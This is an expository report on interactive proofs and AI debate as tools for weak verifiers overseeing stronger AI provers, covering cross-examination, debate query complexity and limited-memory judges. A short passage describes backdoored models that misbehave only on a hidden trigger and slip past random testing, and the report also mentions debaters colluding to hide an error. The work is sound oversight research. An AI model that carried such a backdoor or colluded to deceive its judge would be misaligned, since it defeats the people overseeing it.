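# Can a restricted verifier check an unrestricted prover?

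## The question and the concepts it needs

In an interactive proof, a weak party checks whether a claim is true by questioning a stronger party it does not trust. Computer scientists have studied such procedures since 1985, and AI safety researchers now use the theory to describe how people might oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Suppose a language model delivers a contract of a thousand clauses to a client who can afford to have a lawyer read only ten. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use a long contract as their motivating example in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, and recall that companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas. If a hundred of the thousand clauses are bad, ten clauses picked at random will include at least one of them about 65% of the time. If only one clause is bad, which is all a malicious drafter would need,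 the chance falls to 1%. The question is whether the client can do better than random sampling by questioning the drafter, or by having a second model attack the first one's work, while the lawyer still reads only ten clauses.

### Verifier and prover

The client here is the *verifier*, the weaker party, who decides whether to accept a claim. The model is the *prover*, the stronger and untrusted party, who argues for it. Formally the claim is that some input *x* belongs to a set *L*, for instance that this contract belongs to the set of contracts that are safe to sign. A proof system for *L* has to meet two conditions:

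- Completeness: if *x* is in *L*, an honest prover who follows the protocol gets the verifier to accept with probability at least *c*.
- Soundness: if *x* is not in *L*, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever the prover does.

The constants satisfy 1 ≥ *c* > 1/2 > *s* ≥ 0, and textbooks often use *c* = 2/3 and *s* = 1/3. The exact values matter little, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and take the majority answer. If a single run is wrong a third of the time, the majority of 101 independent runs is wrong less than once in a thousand.

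Completeness requires only that one honest prover succeed. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, so theorists usually assume that the prover has unlimited computing power and malicious intent. This assumption is useful even though no language model has unlimited power, because the verifier then doesn't need to know the prover's abilities or aims. A guarantee that holds against an unlimited liar also holds against a weaker one, and against a well-meaning prover that has made a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a language model this way, as a prover with unbounded computation and a private state (its weights and any documents it has retrieved) that the verifier cannot see. A weaker guarantee is sometimes enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes statistical soundness, which holds against cheating provers with unlimited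 computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against those that run in a feasible amount of time.

The classical theory also allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, which can make a theorem look more useful than it is. Some protocols are complete only because the honest prover does work that no real machine could do. Researchers call a protocol *doubly efficient* if the honest prover runs in feasible time and the verifier does far less work than the prover.

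Whether a clause is acceptable depends on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a program. Theorists represent this judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a party can question but cannot inspect. In the formal model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a machine writes down a question and receives a one-bit answer in a single step. The prover's access to the oracle stands for a trained model's ability to predict what people would say, and the verifier's access stands for asking an actual person, so only the verifier's questions use human time. As Irving explains in a post on systematic human error, the theory of debate assumes that a lengthy checking process, with a human as its oracle, would give a safe answer if somebody ran it in full. The theorems show how to skip most of the steps in that process, but they don't prove that the full process would be safe.

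### Ways to limit a verifier

"Weak" can mean several things, and most of the results in this field concern one particular weakness:

- Bits read. The client with ten clauses has this limit. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verified computation, repeat a journalist's illustration: a million diners run up an enormous bill, and there is a way to rewrite it so that a few queries show whether the total is right.
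- Running time. The owner of a laptop rents a cloud server for a week-long computation and can spend a minute checking the result.
- Memory. A clerk watches a million payments go past once and can keep only a few running totals.
- Random bits. An inspector with no source of chance has to visit on a timetable that the factory can work out in advance.
- Questions to a human. A checking program reads the whole contract quickly, but may consult the lawyer only a dozen times.
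- The set of inputs the verifier may ever see. A reviewer sees only sentences from a fixed list that somebody has vetted beforehand, which is the idea behind the low-bandwidth overseer.

These limits have different consequences. A limit on reading matters little when two provers argue against each other. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every problem such a debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A lack of random bits matters much more when there is a single prover. *iSMC* (2026), a paper on software that checks hardware and program designs, repeats the standard result that interaction with a prover adds power only if the verifier acts at random. Otherwise the prover can predict every question and write out the entire conversation beforehand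 as an ordinary proof. Two opposed provers avoid this problem because the rival asks the difficult questions, and the judge in the 2026 debate paper uses no randomness.

A designer deliberately imposes the last limit on the list, a fixed set of inputs, to shield the overseer from anything that might mislead or manipulate him. The other limits come from the verifier's lack of resources.

### Complexity classes and Shamir's theorem

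Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length *n*. Growth is *polynomial* if it stays below some fixed power of *n*, and *exponential* if it is like that of 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰, so theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". This report uses four classes repeatedly.

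| Class | Problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those a computer can solve in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Those where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Is there a timetable without clashes? |
| PSPACE | Those a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win at Go, with a limit on the number of turns? |
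| NEXP | Those where every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time | Can one colour a board 2ⁿ squares wide so that no two neighbours break a given list of rules? |

Each class contains the ones above it. NEXP is provably larger than NP, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P, although nearly everyone in the field expects it to be.

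NP corresponds to the most familiar kind of proof, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it. A verifier that can also converse with the prover and toss coins can check much more. Let IP be the class of problems for which a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power can convince such a verifier in polynomial time, with completeness and soundness as above. Adi Shamir's theorem of 1992 states that IP = PSPACE. The verifier can therefore check the outcome of a computation that would take exponential time to run, provided that the computation fits in polynomial memory. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes how a polynomial-time verifier with two provers who cannot communicate with each other can check even the exponentially long computations that define NEXP, by checking the provers' answers against each other.

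Shamir's theorem applies only to computations with an exact mathematical definition. The theorem does not *relativise*, meaning it can fail when the computation uses an oracle. The contract is such a case because it needs a lawyer's judgement.

### Debate and amplification

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who said the most useful true things. One model's win is the other's loss. In the contract case, one debater would say that the contract is safe, the other would point to clause 412, and the first would have to defend that clause or lose. A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument through an enormous tree of possible ones. In a debate over how many primes there are below some huge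 number, Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and they continue until the judge has only a single number to test. If both sides play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE through debate, and this still holds when an oracle is added. Real models and people may not come close to perfect play. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his co-authors call an empirical question for any given setting. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, so they look for ways to manage with one prover.

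*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of amplification, a method that has no opponent. A human faces a question that is too hard to answer alone, splits it into subquestions, passes each to a copy of the current model, and puts together an answer from the replies. The developers then train the model to produce that answer by itself. At first the model's replies are useless, and the human can settle only easy questions. Once the model has learned those, the human can rely on it for pieces of slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. The human never needs to see the whole contract. He might ask whether clause 12 and clause 340 define "loss" in the same way, and a copy of the model would look up the two clauses. Christiano and his co-authors tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance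 between two points in a network of 64. The model learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But they used a hand-written program in place of the human, and they note that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real questions.

The ideal end point of this process is a tree of people. A human answers a question with the help of copies of himself, each of whom may consult further copies, and so on. Paul Christiano named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each person asks ten subquestions, six levels of consultation require more than a million people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, identifies HCH as the limit of amplification by imitation, which training would reach only with infinite data, an infinitely large model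 and infinite time. HCH is useful as a definition of what amplification is meant to approximate. How much it can do depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones, and Hubinger worries that some problems may need an insight that no division of labour reproduces.

### One answer, average behaviour, every input

So far the claim has been about one contract. A client may instead want to check a claim about the model that wrote it, and how hard that is depends heavily on the claim's exact wording.

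Checking one answer means checking that *y* is the correct output of a given computation on a given input *x*. Woodcock and colleagues contrast this with program verification, which aims to show that a program always meets its specification. Checking one computation does not show that the program was the right one to run, or that it will work correctly on the next input. Chen and colleagues describe one mixed case, "self-proving" models, which accompany each answer with an interactive proof of it. These models have ordinary soundness, which protects the verifier on every answer, but their completeness is only distributional, meaning that the model can usually prove its correct answers on the inputs that users typically send.

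A claim about average behaviour concerns a distribution *D* of inputs, such as the questions customers ask a chatbot. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) expresses average behaviour as the expected value of *f*(*X*) for *X* drawn from *D*, where *f* is 1 if the output passes some test and 0 if it fails. Accuracy and harmlessness both fit this form. Without help, an auditor needs on the order of 1/*g*² samples to distinguish two pass rates that differ by *g*, or roughly ten thousand for a difference of one percentage point. A related aim is to show that a model is probably approximately correct with respect to a distribution and a class of rival hypotheses. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this in 2020 as PAC verification, according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024).

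A model can perform well on average and still fail disastrously on a particular input. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses backdoors, which are changes to a model that make it behave differently on a particular trigger input and that may be impossible to detect before the trigger arrives. If the trigger is one specific 100-bit string, a random string of that length matches it with a probability below 1 in 10³⁰. Any feasible number of random tests would almost certainly miss it, and the backdoor would barely change the model's average score.

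In principle, a verifier can check even the claim about every input. If the model's weights are available and a program can recognise a bad output, a machine could try all inputs of a given length one at a time, reusing the same memory, so the question is in PSPACE. By Shamir's theorem, a polynomial-time verifier can then check a proof of the claim. However, the honest prover might have to do something close to that exhaustive search, and the theorem does not apply where only a human can recognise a bad output. In a debate, the rival would need to produce only one input that triggers a bad output. A rival with unlimited computing power would always find such an input if one exists, but a real rival might not.

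## How two debaters let a judge decide by reading a few bits

### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements, then outputs yes or no. What the scheme can decide depends on the number of statements. With none, the judge can decide only problems in P. If Alice may make one statement *x*, the answer is yes when some *x* makes *H* accept, which is the definition of NP. If Bob may then reply, Alice needs an *x* that makes *H* accept whatever his reply *y* is, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds a quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. The mathematics is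 much older than the safety proposal, and Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits it to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer.

Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, which is one half of the claim that it reaches exactly PSPACE. A machine can work out who wins under best play by trying every possible sequence of statements, one at a time. It has to store only the current sequence and the results so far at each point along it, and it can reuse the same memory for the next sequence. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory.

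Two debaters can also argue about any computation that fits in polynomial memory, however long it runs. A deterministic computation with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it stops, it does so within 2ᵐ steps, because returning to an earlier state would start an endless loop. Alice claims that the computation leads from its starting state to "yes", and she writes down the state it reaches halfway. If her claim is false, then her claim about at least one of the two halves is also false, whatever midpoint she names. Bob picks that half, Alice names its midpoint, and they repeat this until one step remains, which the judge checks. If her original claim is true, she can name the true midpoints, which leaves Bob no false claim to pick. With 100 bits of memory, the computation can run for more than 10³⁰ steps, but the debate takes about 100 rounds.

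The debate over the number of primes in the previous section uses the same halving. Irving and his co-authors note that this protocol works only for deterministic computations. It still works if the computation queries an oracle, because when the one remaining step is a query, the judge can put it to the oracle directly. They also call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, because they don't expect any machine-learning system that people can train in practice to solve everything in PSPACE.

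### Counting what the judge reads

In the example with 100 bits of memory, the judge reads about 100 midpoints of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits. A computer can easily read that many, but it is a lot for a person, and the number grows with the square of the memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask in their 2026 paper how much of a debate the judge has to read.

They consider a function *f* that takes an input *x* of *n* bits and returns 0 or 1. Alice argues that *f*(*x*) = 0 and Bob that *f*(*x*) = 1. The two take turns writing one bit each for a fixed number of rounds, *k*. A judge that uses no randomness then reads some bits of the input and some bits of the transcript, choosing each place in the light of what it has read so far, and names a winner. The debate is valid for *f* if two conditions hold:

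- Whenever *f*(*x*) = 0, Alice has a strategy that wins against anything Bob writes.
- Whenever *f*(*x*) = 1, Bob has a strategy that wins against anything Alice writes.

The *debate query complexity* of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to do this. It counts bits read from both the input and the transcript, but not the length of the debate, so the debaters may write far more than the judge reads. In one sentence of the paper's definition, the judge knows the input and the debaters do not. This must be a mistake, because according to the remarks that follow, both debaters see the input, and the proofs count every input bit the judge reads.

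### Cross-examination

The paper's main results use a technique called cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors trace it partly to research at OpenAI in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Cross-examination starts from a circuit for *f*. A circuit is a network of *gates*, each of which computes one bit from two, such as AND or XOR (which gives 1 if its two inputs differ). A gate's two bits may come from the input or from earlier gates, and the last gate gives the value of *f*. The size *s* of a circuit is its number of gates.

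1. Alice writes down a value for every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate. This takes log *s* bits, where log is the logarithm to base 2.
3. The judge reads Bob's log *s* bits, the value Alice wrote for that gate, and the two bits that go into it.
4. Bob wins if Alice's value does not follow from those two bits, or if he has named the last gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

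If *f*(*x*) = 0, Alice can write the true values. The last of them is 0 and every gate is correct, so Bob loses wherever he points. If *f*(*x*) = 1 and Alice writes the true values, the last one is 1 and Bob points to it. If she writes a 0 there, at least one of her values is false. The first false value, in the order in which the circuit computes them, comes from a gate whose inputs are both right, so the error is visible at that gate alone. Either way Bob can win. The judge has read log *s* + 3 bits, which gives the paper's basic bound:

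DQC(*f*) ≤ log *s* + 3.

The parity of nine bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A judge working alone must read all nine, since changing any bit changes the answer. A chain of eight XOR gates computes the parity, with each gate adding one more bit to the running result. Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1, which contains five ones, so the parity is 1 and Bob is right. Alice wants the last gate to show 0, so she gives a false value for gate 5 and computes the later gates from it correctly.

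| Gate | Takes in | True value | Alice writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bit 1 (1) and bit 2 (0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | gate 1 and bit 3 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | gate 2 and bit 4 (1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | gate 3 and bit 5 (0) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | gate 4 and bit 6 (0) | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | gate 5 and bit 7 (1) | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | gate 6 and bit 8 (0) | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | gate 7 and bit 9 (1) | 1 | 0 |

Alice's values at gates 6, 7 and 8 are all wrong, but each follows correctly from the wrong value before it. Only her value at gate 5 doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob names that gate with three bits. The judge then reads Alice's 1 at gate 4, bit 6 of the input, which is 0, and Alice's 0 at gate 5. Since 1 XOR 0 is 1, Alice loses. The judge has read six bits instead of nine, only one of them from the input.

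The saving depends on which gates the circuit can use. Morizumi (2015), in *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits*, repeats the known result that a circuit without XOR gates (or their negations) needs exactly 3(*n* − 1) gates to compute the parity of *n* bits. For nine bits, that is 24 gates, so Bob needs five bits to name one and the judge reads eight. The difference hardly matters at larger sizes. The parity of a million bits takes 999,999 XOR gates, so Bob's pointer is 20 bits long and the judge reads 23 bits, compared with 25 without XOR gates.

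Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol, based on a game from Karchmer and Wigderson, in which nobody writes out the whole computation. The debaters walk backwards through a circuit of AND and OR gates, starting from the output. At an AND gate that should give 0, Alice points to an input that is 0. At an OR gate that should give 1, Bob points to an input that is 1. The walk ends at a single bit of *x*. The judge reads the walk and that bit, so the number of bits it reads is the depth of the circuit (the longest path from input to output) plus one. For the parity of a million bits, a tree of XORs has 20 levels and each XOR takes two levels of AND and OR, so the judge reads 41 bits. The walk is better for very shallow circuits, while cross-examination is better for small circuits with long chains of gates. For a circuit of depth *n* with *n*² gates, the judge reads about *n* bits with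 the walk and 2 log *n* + 3 with cross-examination.

### What logarithmic reading can decide

Bob can point to an error in any computation that Alice writes out, including the judge's own computation of its verdict. This leads to the paper's main theorem, that a judge reading O(log *n*) bits (at most a constant times log *n*) can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly.

The "/poly" stands for *advice*. For each input length *n*, the machine receives an extra string of polynomial length, which may depend on *n* but not on the particular input, and which need not be computable. The theorem has to allow for advice because the definition of debate query complexity lets every input length have its own judge. For example, a function might be 0 on all inputs of some lengths and 1 on all inputs of the others, with no algorithm able to compute which lengths are which. For each length, some judge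 outputs the right constant without reading anything, so the function's debate query complexity is zero even though no program can decide it. With one bit of advice per length giving that constant, a machine can decide the function.

For one direction, suppose that *f* is in PSPACE/poly. By the halving argument, there is a polynomial-length debate about *f* whose judge can be written as a circuit of polynomial size *m*. Alice and Bob hold this debate in full. Alice then writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit when it runs on the transcript, and Bob either points to a wrong gate or points out that the verdict goes his way. A new judge checks only that place and reads log *m* + 3 bits, which is *c* log *n* + 3 if *m* is *n*ᶜ. For an input of a thousand bits and a judge's circuit of a billion gates, the new judge reads 33 bits. Repeating the construction on the new judge doesn't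 reduce this number. A judge that reads ℓ bits can depend on close to 2^ℓ different places, in which case its circuit has about that many gates and a second round would just add another 3 bits.

Conversely, suppose that a judge needs only *a* log *n* bits. Each bit it reads sends it to one of two next places, so over all possible runs it can look at fewer than *n*ᵃ different places. The debaters can therefore drop every round that the judge never looks at, which shortens the debate to polynomial length. A later move might depend on a dropped one, so the honest debater imagines an arbitrary move by the opponent in the missing round and carries on as if it had happened. The judge's whole procedure also fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice. The table lists where to look next for every sequence of bits read so far, and who wins for every complete sequence. The result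 is an ordinary debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge, which the first theorem places in PSPACE, with advice.

Limiting how much the judge reads barely reduces the power of debate, but limiting the judge's memory can reduce it much more. According to *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012), a judge with constant memory and a constant number of coin tosses can decide only problems in P when both debaters see everything.

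### How few bits are enough

The same counting of places gives a lower bound. A judge that reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ places it might look at. If *f* depends on all *n* bits of its input, those places must include every input bit, so ℓ must be greater than log *n*. For the parity of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and with cross-examination it reads 23.

The upper bound on how many bits the judge needs to read grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. It is about 43 bits for a circuit of 10¹² gates and about 63 for one of 10¹⁸. The main theorem hides this growth in its constant. On a million-bit input, the bound for a judge's circuit of size *n*ᶜ is about 20*c* + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems therefore don't support their conclusion that for inputs of a million bits the judge needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity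 of the problem being decided". Twenty is the lower bound, and cross-examination comes close to it only when the circuit doesn't have many more gates than the input has bits.

The remark is badly wrong for most functions. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) recalls Shannon's counting argument that almost all functions of *n* bits need circuits of size 2ⁿ/*n*. The logarithm of that size is *n* − log *n*, so cross-examination barely reduces what the judge has to read. No other protocol could reduce it much either. The judge's rule determines the function, and a judge that reads ℓ bits has at most about 2 to the power (ℓ + 2)·2^ℓ possible rules, while there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions. So for nearly every function of a million bits, the judge has to read all but about 20 of them. But these functions look random, and few people would ever want to decide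 one. For problems that people might really debate, 43 or 63 bits is still very little, and most of those bits are Bob's pointer, which software can follow.

Whether any such problem truly needs 43 bits is another matter, and there is a reason why nobody has shown it. If a problem in NP had a debate query complexity of at least log *n* + 6, then log *s* + 3 would have to be at least log *n* + 6 for its smallest circuit, so *s* would be at least 8*n*. The best lower bounds known for explicit functions are far below that. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) puts them at about 5*n* gates when XOR gates are not allowed and 3.1*n* when every kind of two-input gate is. A preprint by Mishra and Santhanam raises the second figure to 3.5*n*, as *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports. A proof that some problem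 in NP costs the judge even six bits more than the minimum would therefore be a breakthrough in one of the hardest areas of complexity theory. (The calculation treats log *s* as a whole number. Since Bob can't send a fraction of a bit, at some input lengths the guaranteed size is only a little over 4*n*, which would still beat 3.5*n*.)

Recent progress on circuit lower bounds doesn't change this comparison. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, build on a result they credit to OpenAI, which shows that some problem needs at least a constant times *m*√(log *m*) two-input gates for infinitely many input lengths *m*. This grows faster than any constant multiple of *m*. But the problem is in E^NP, a class that allows exponential time and an NP oracle, and no such bound is known for a problem in NP. According to Brown-Cohen and his co-authors,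 either every efficiently computable function has very low debate query complexity, or debates offer a new way to prove that some functions need large circuits.

### Judges that toss coins

Randomising the judge does not let it read much less than log *n* bits, although random choices often reduce how much an algorithm has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if *f* depends on all its bits, their version of a randomised judge, which may be wrong a third of the time, still has to read at least log *n* − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input.

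The proof constructs transcripts that don't reveal which of two inputs the debate is about. For each position *i*, it takes two inputs that differ only in bit *i* and have different values of *f*. Alice plays her honest strategy for the input where she is right, and Bob plays his for the other, each responding to what the other writes. The resulting transcript could arise on either input, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading bit *i*. Once its coin tosses are fixed, a judge that reads fewer than log *n* − 3 bits can look at fewer than *n*/8 different positions across all its possible runs. For at least seven-eighths of the positions, it therefore never reads bit *i* and gets one input of the pair wrong. Its error rate over all the pairs is at least 7/16, which is more than a third.

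An older theorem seems to contradict this. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format with two debaters in which, on an input of length *n*, the judge tosses O(log *n*) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate. Parity is in PSPACE, so a constant number of bits would seem to be enough for it.

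The explanation is that the 1995 definition counts only the bits the judge reads from the debate. The judge is a polynomial-time machine that also receives all of *x*, so it can find the parity of a million bits without a debate by adding them up. Condon and her co-authors point out that with no coins and a constant number of debate bits, the judge can decide only problems in P, which it could solve alone.

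The two papers also define a randomised judge differently. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors start from a fixed rule that determines the winner for every input and transcript. Their randomised judge must reproduce that rule's verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every transcript in which the correct side has played honestly. The 1995 paper has no such rule. The same transcript can give different winners for different coin tosses, so the conditions on the judge concern how often each side wins under best play. If the answer is yes, the player arguing for yes can make the judge accept with certainty, and if it is no, the opponent can keep the probability of acceptance to at most a half. This judge must also choose which places in the debate to read before reading any of them.

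The looser definition would not by itself reduce the number of bits read to a constant if input bits counted too. Even if a judge of the 1995 kind could choose each place to read as it went along, it would have to accept one of the two inputs with certainty and the other at most half the time on the transcript built for position *i*. It would therefore have to read bit *i* with probability at least a half. This holds for every *i*, so the places it might read must include, on average over its coin tosses, at least half of the input. That requires reading more than log *n* − 1 bits. If the judge had to fix its places in advance, it would need to read *n*/2 bits. The constant in the 1995 theorem therefore depends on not counting the input bits that the judge reads.

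Even with free input, it is hard to judge a long debate from a constant number of its bits. Condon and her co-authors solve this in two stages, first finding a format in which the judge needs only a constant number of rounds. They treat the debate as a game in which the players take turns setting *n* variables in a formula, one trying to make the formula true and the other false. In every round, a player repeats all his earlier replies to the opponent's choices and adds a reply to the newest one. If both play properly, the last two rounds contain the complete game, so the judge can see there who won. A losing player's only hope is to stall, so that the game in the last two rounds is incomplete. The judge then picks a random earlier round and the one before it, and checks them against the end of the debate. A player who stalls for long has to contradict himself in many rounds. With more than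 4*n* rounds, a cheater arguing that the formula is true succeeds less than half the time.

The second stage lets the judge read a few bits instead of whole rounds. The players write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different moves differ in many places. At the end, the player arguing for "true" adds proofs that the judge would have accepted the debate. These proofs rely on the PCP theorem, which states that every true claim in NP has a proof that a randomised checker can test by reading a constant number of its bits. (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", and the debates are called probabilistically checkable debate systems.) The original construction makes the debate much longer, though still polynomial. Drucker later reduced the length to the size *s* of the original judge's circuit, up to powers of log *s*, with slightly more than log *s* random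 bits.

Condon and her co-authors were mainly interested in what such debates imply about approximation. In the formula game, for example, approximating to within some fixed accuracy the number of conditions one player can guarantee is as hard as computing it exactly. For oversight, the choice between the two measures depends on how much the judge can read. A program that can scan the whole contract but not a vast debate about it fits the 1995 model. When the client's lawyer can read only ten clauses, what the lawyer reads of the contract also counts, and the lower bound of about log *n* applies.

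### What the theorems assume

Both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the halving protocol, an honest Alice has to know the state of a computation after perhaps 10³⁰ steps before she can name the midpoint. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed their protocols so that the honest debater doesn't need this much computing power. The 2026 paper leaves open whether a judge can still decide by reading a logarithmic number of bits when the debaters have limited power.

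The theorems also assume that the debater who is right plays well. If Bob had failed to find the error at gate 5 in the parity example and pointed to gate 6 instead, the judge would have seen a correct gate and given the win to Alice. The same would have happened if the debaters had agreed that Bob would not point out the error.

Nobody may change the transcript once it is written. Alice has to commit to a value for every gate before Bob points to one. If she could fill in the values after seeing his choice, she could always invent three consistent bits, because the judge never compares them with the rest of the computation. The judge's view of the input has to be equally reliable. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never shown.

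Finally, the judge's decision rule has to be a circuit that both debaters know. Alice writes down its gates, and Bob objects that a particular gate is wrong. A lawyer's opinion on whether clause 412 is acceptable isn't available as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two open problems of this kind: what happens to the number of queries when the judge is opaque, such as a large language model, and what happens when the protocol has to include questions about human values.

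## Judges with little memory or attention

The judge in the previous section could jump to any place in the transcript. In *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, Demirci and Say study a judge that hears the debate only once, in order, and never speaks. Its memory holds a fixed number of bits, however long the input is, but it can reread the input by moving a single reading head back and forth along it. One debater, the prover, argues that the input has a certain property, and the other, the refuter, argues that it doesn't.

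### Coin tosses instead of memory

Without coin tosses, such a judge can decide only the *regular languages*, the problems that a machine with fixed memory can solve without help, so the debate is useless to it. For example, it can decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which takes a single bit of memory, but not whether a word reads the same in both directions, because a long enough word has more letters to compare than the judge can remember. If the judge may toss a constant number of coins that the debaters can't see, it can decide every problem in P.

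The word that reads the same in both directions shows how. A machine with two reading heads could start one at each end and move them towards each other, comparing letters as it went. The judge has only one head, so it relies on the prover for the other:

1. The judge tosses a coin to choose one of the two heads, and follows that head's path with its own.
2. At each step, the prover announces the letters under both heads.
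3. The judge rejects if the two announced letters differ, or if the letter under its own head isn't the one announced.

If the word reads the same both ways, the prover tells the truth and always passes. If it doesn't, the two heads eventually reach different letters, and the prover has to lie about at least one of them to avoid rejection. The judge is following that head, and so catches the lie, with probability at least 1/2. If the judge and prover go through the word ten times, with a new coin toss each time, the probability that the prover avoids being caught is below one in a thousand.

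The refuter has nothing to do in this example, but the general protocol needs one. The position of a head on an input of length *n* is a number from 1 to *n*, so a machine with *k* heads can store about *k* log *n* bits in their positions. If two opposed players choose the moves, such machines can decide exactly the problems in P. For instance, the prover and the refuter could take the backward walk through a circuit from the previous section, with the heads marking the current gate. The prover also announces what all *k* heads are reading, and the judge uses *r* coin tosses to pick one head to check, where *r* is log *k* rounded up. If the prover's claim is false, the refuter can always choose moves that lead the machine to "no", so the prover has to lie about what some head is reading. The judge catches the lie with probability at least 1 in 2ʳ, which is one in eight for eight heads. After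 35 runs with eight heads, the prover's chance of escaping every time is below 1%, and the judge has tossed 105 coins, regardless of the input's length.

This proof uses what Demirci and Say call the weak definition of debate checking, under which the judge may accept a false claim with at most a small probability ε but doesn't have to reject it. A cheating prover can misreport one head so that the machine runs forever, and the debate then never ends unless the judge is following that head. With eight heads, the probability that the debate never ends can be as high as 7/8.

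The strong definition requires the judge to reject a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε. To satisfy it, Demirci and Say have the judge first toss some extra coins. On some outcomes it rejects immediately, and otherwise it listens to a single run. With eight reading heads, the judge rejects immediately with probability 7/16. Overall, it accepts true claims 56% of the time and rejects false ones at least 51% of the time. Both figures are above one half, as the theorem requires, but little better than guessing. Repetition doesn't help because the prover can stall in the first run. A judge with memory proportional to log *n* can avoid this problem by counting steps and rejecting any debate that runs too long.

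That extra memory doesn't let the judge decide any more problems. The judge tosses a constant number of coins, r, so we can replace it with 2ʳ judges that toss no coins, one for each way the coins might land, all listening to the same debate. A machine with logarithmic memory can keep track of all of them, and when two players choose its moves, such a machine can decide only problems in P.

### Messages the prover can't see

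Demirci and Say also let the refuter pass messages to the judge that the prover never sees. This secrecy makes the judge far more powerful, even without coins. Suppose the question is whether a computation that uses *n* cells of memory ends in "yes". The prover writes out the contents of all *n* cells after every step. If the prover sees none of the refuter's messages, its statements can't depend on them, so a refuter with unlimited computing power can predict where the first false entry will come. Just before that, the refuter tells the judge to watch the cell. The judge remembers the values of the cell and its neighbours, moves its head along the input to count off *n* symbols, and checks whether the cell's next value follows from them. If the prover could see the signal, it would write a consistent value in that cell and put the false entry somewhere else.

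The table shows how the class of decidable problems changes. NSPACE(*n*) contains the problems that a machine that can make lucky guesses can solve with memory proportional to *n*. E and EXPTIME contain the problems that an ordinary machine can solve in exponential time. The exponent is proportional to *n* for E and can be any polynomial in *n* for EXPTIME.

| Refuter's messages that the prover sees | Constant memory, no coins | Constant memory, constant number of coins | Logarithmic memory, polynomial time, any number of coins |
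|---|---|---|---|
| All | Regular languages | P | PSPACE |
| None | NSPACE(*n*) | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Some | E | EXPTIME | PSPACE |

The third column also shows what a judge with logarithmic memory and unlimited time can decide without coins. In all three kinds of debate, a few secret coin tosses therefore give a judge as much power as memory that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

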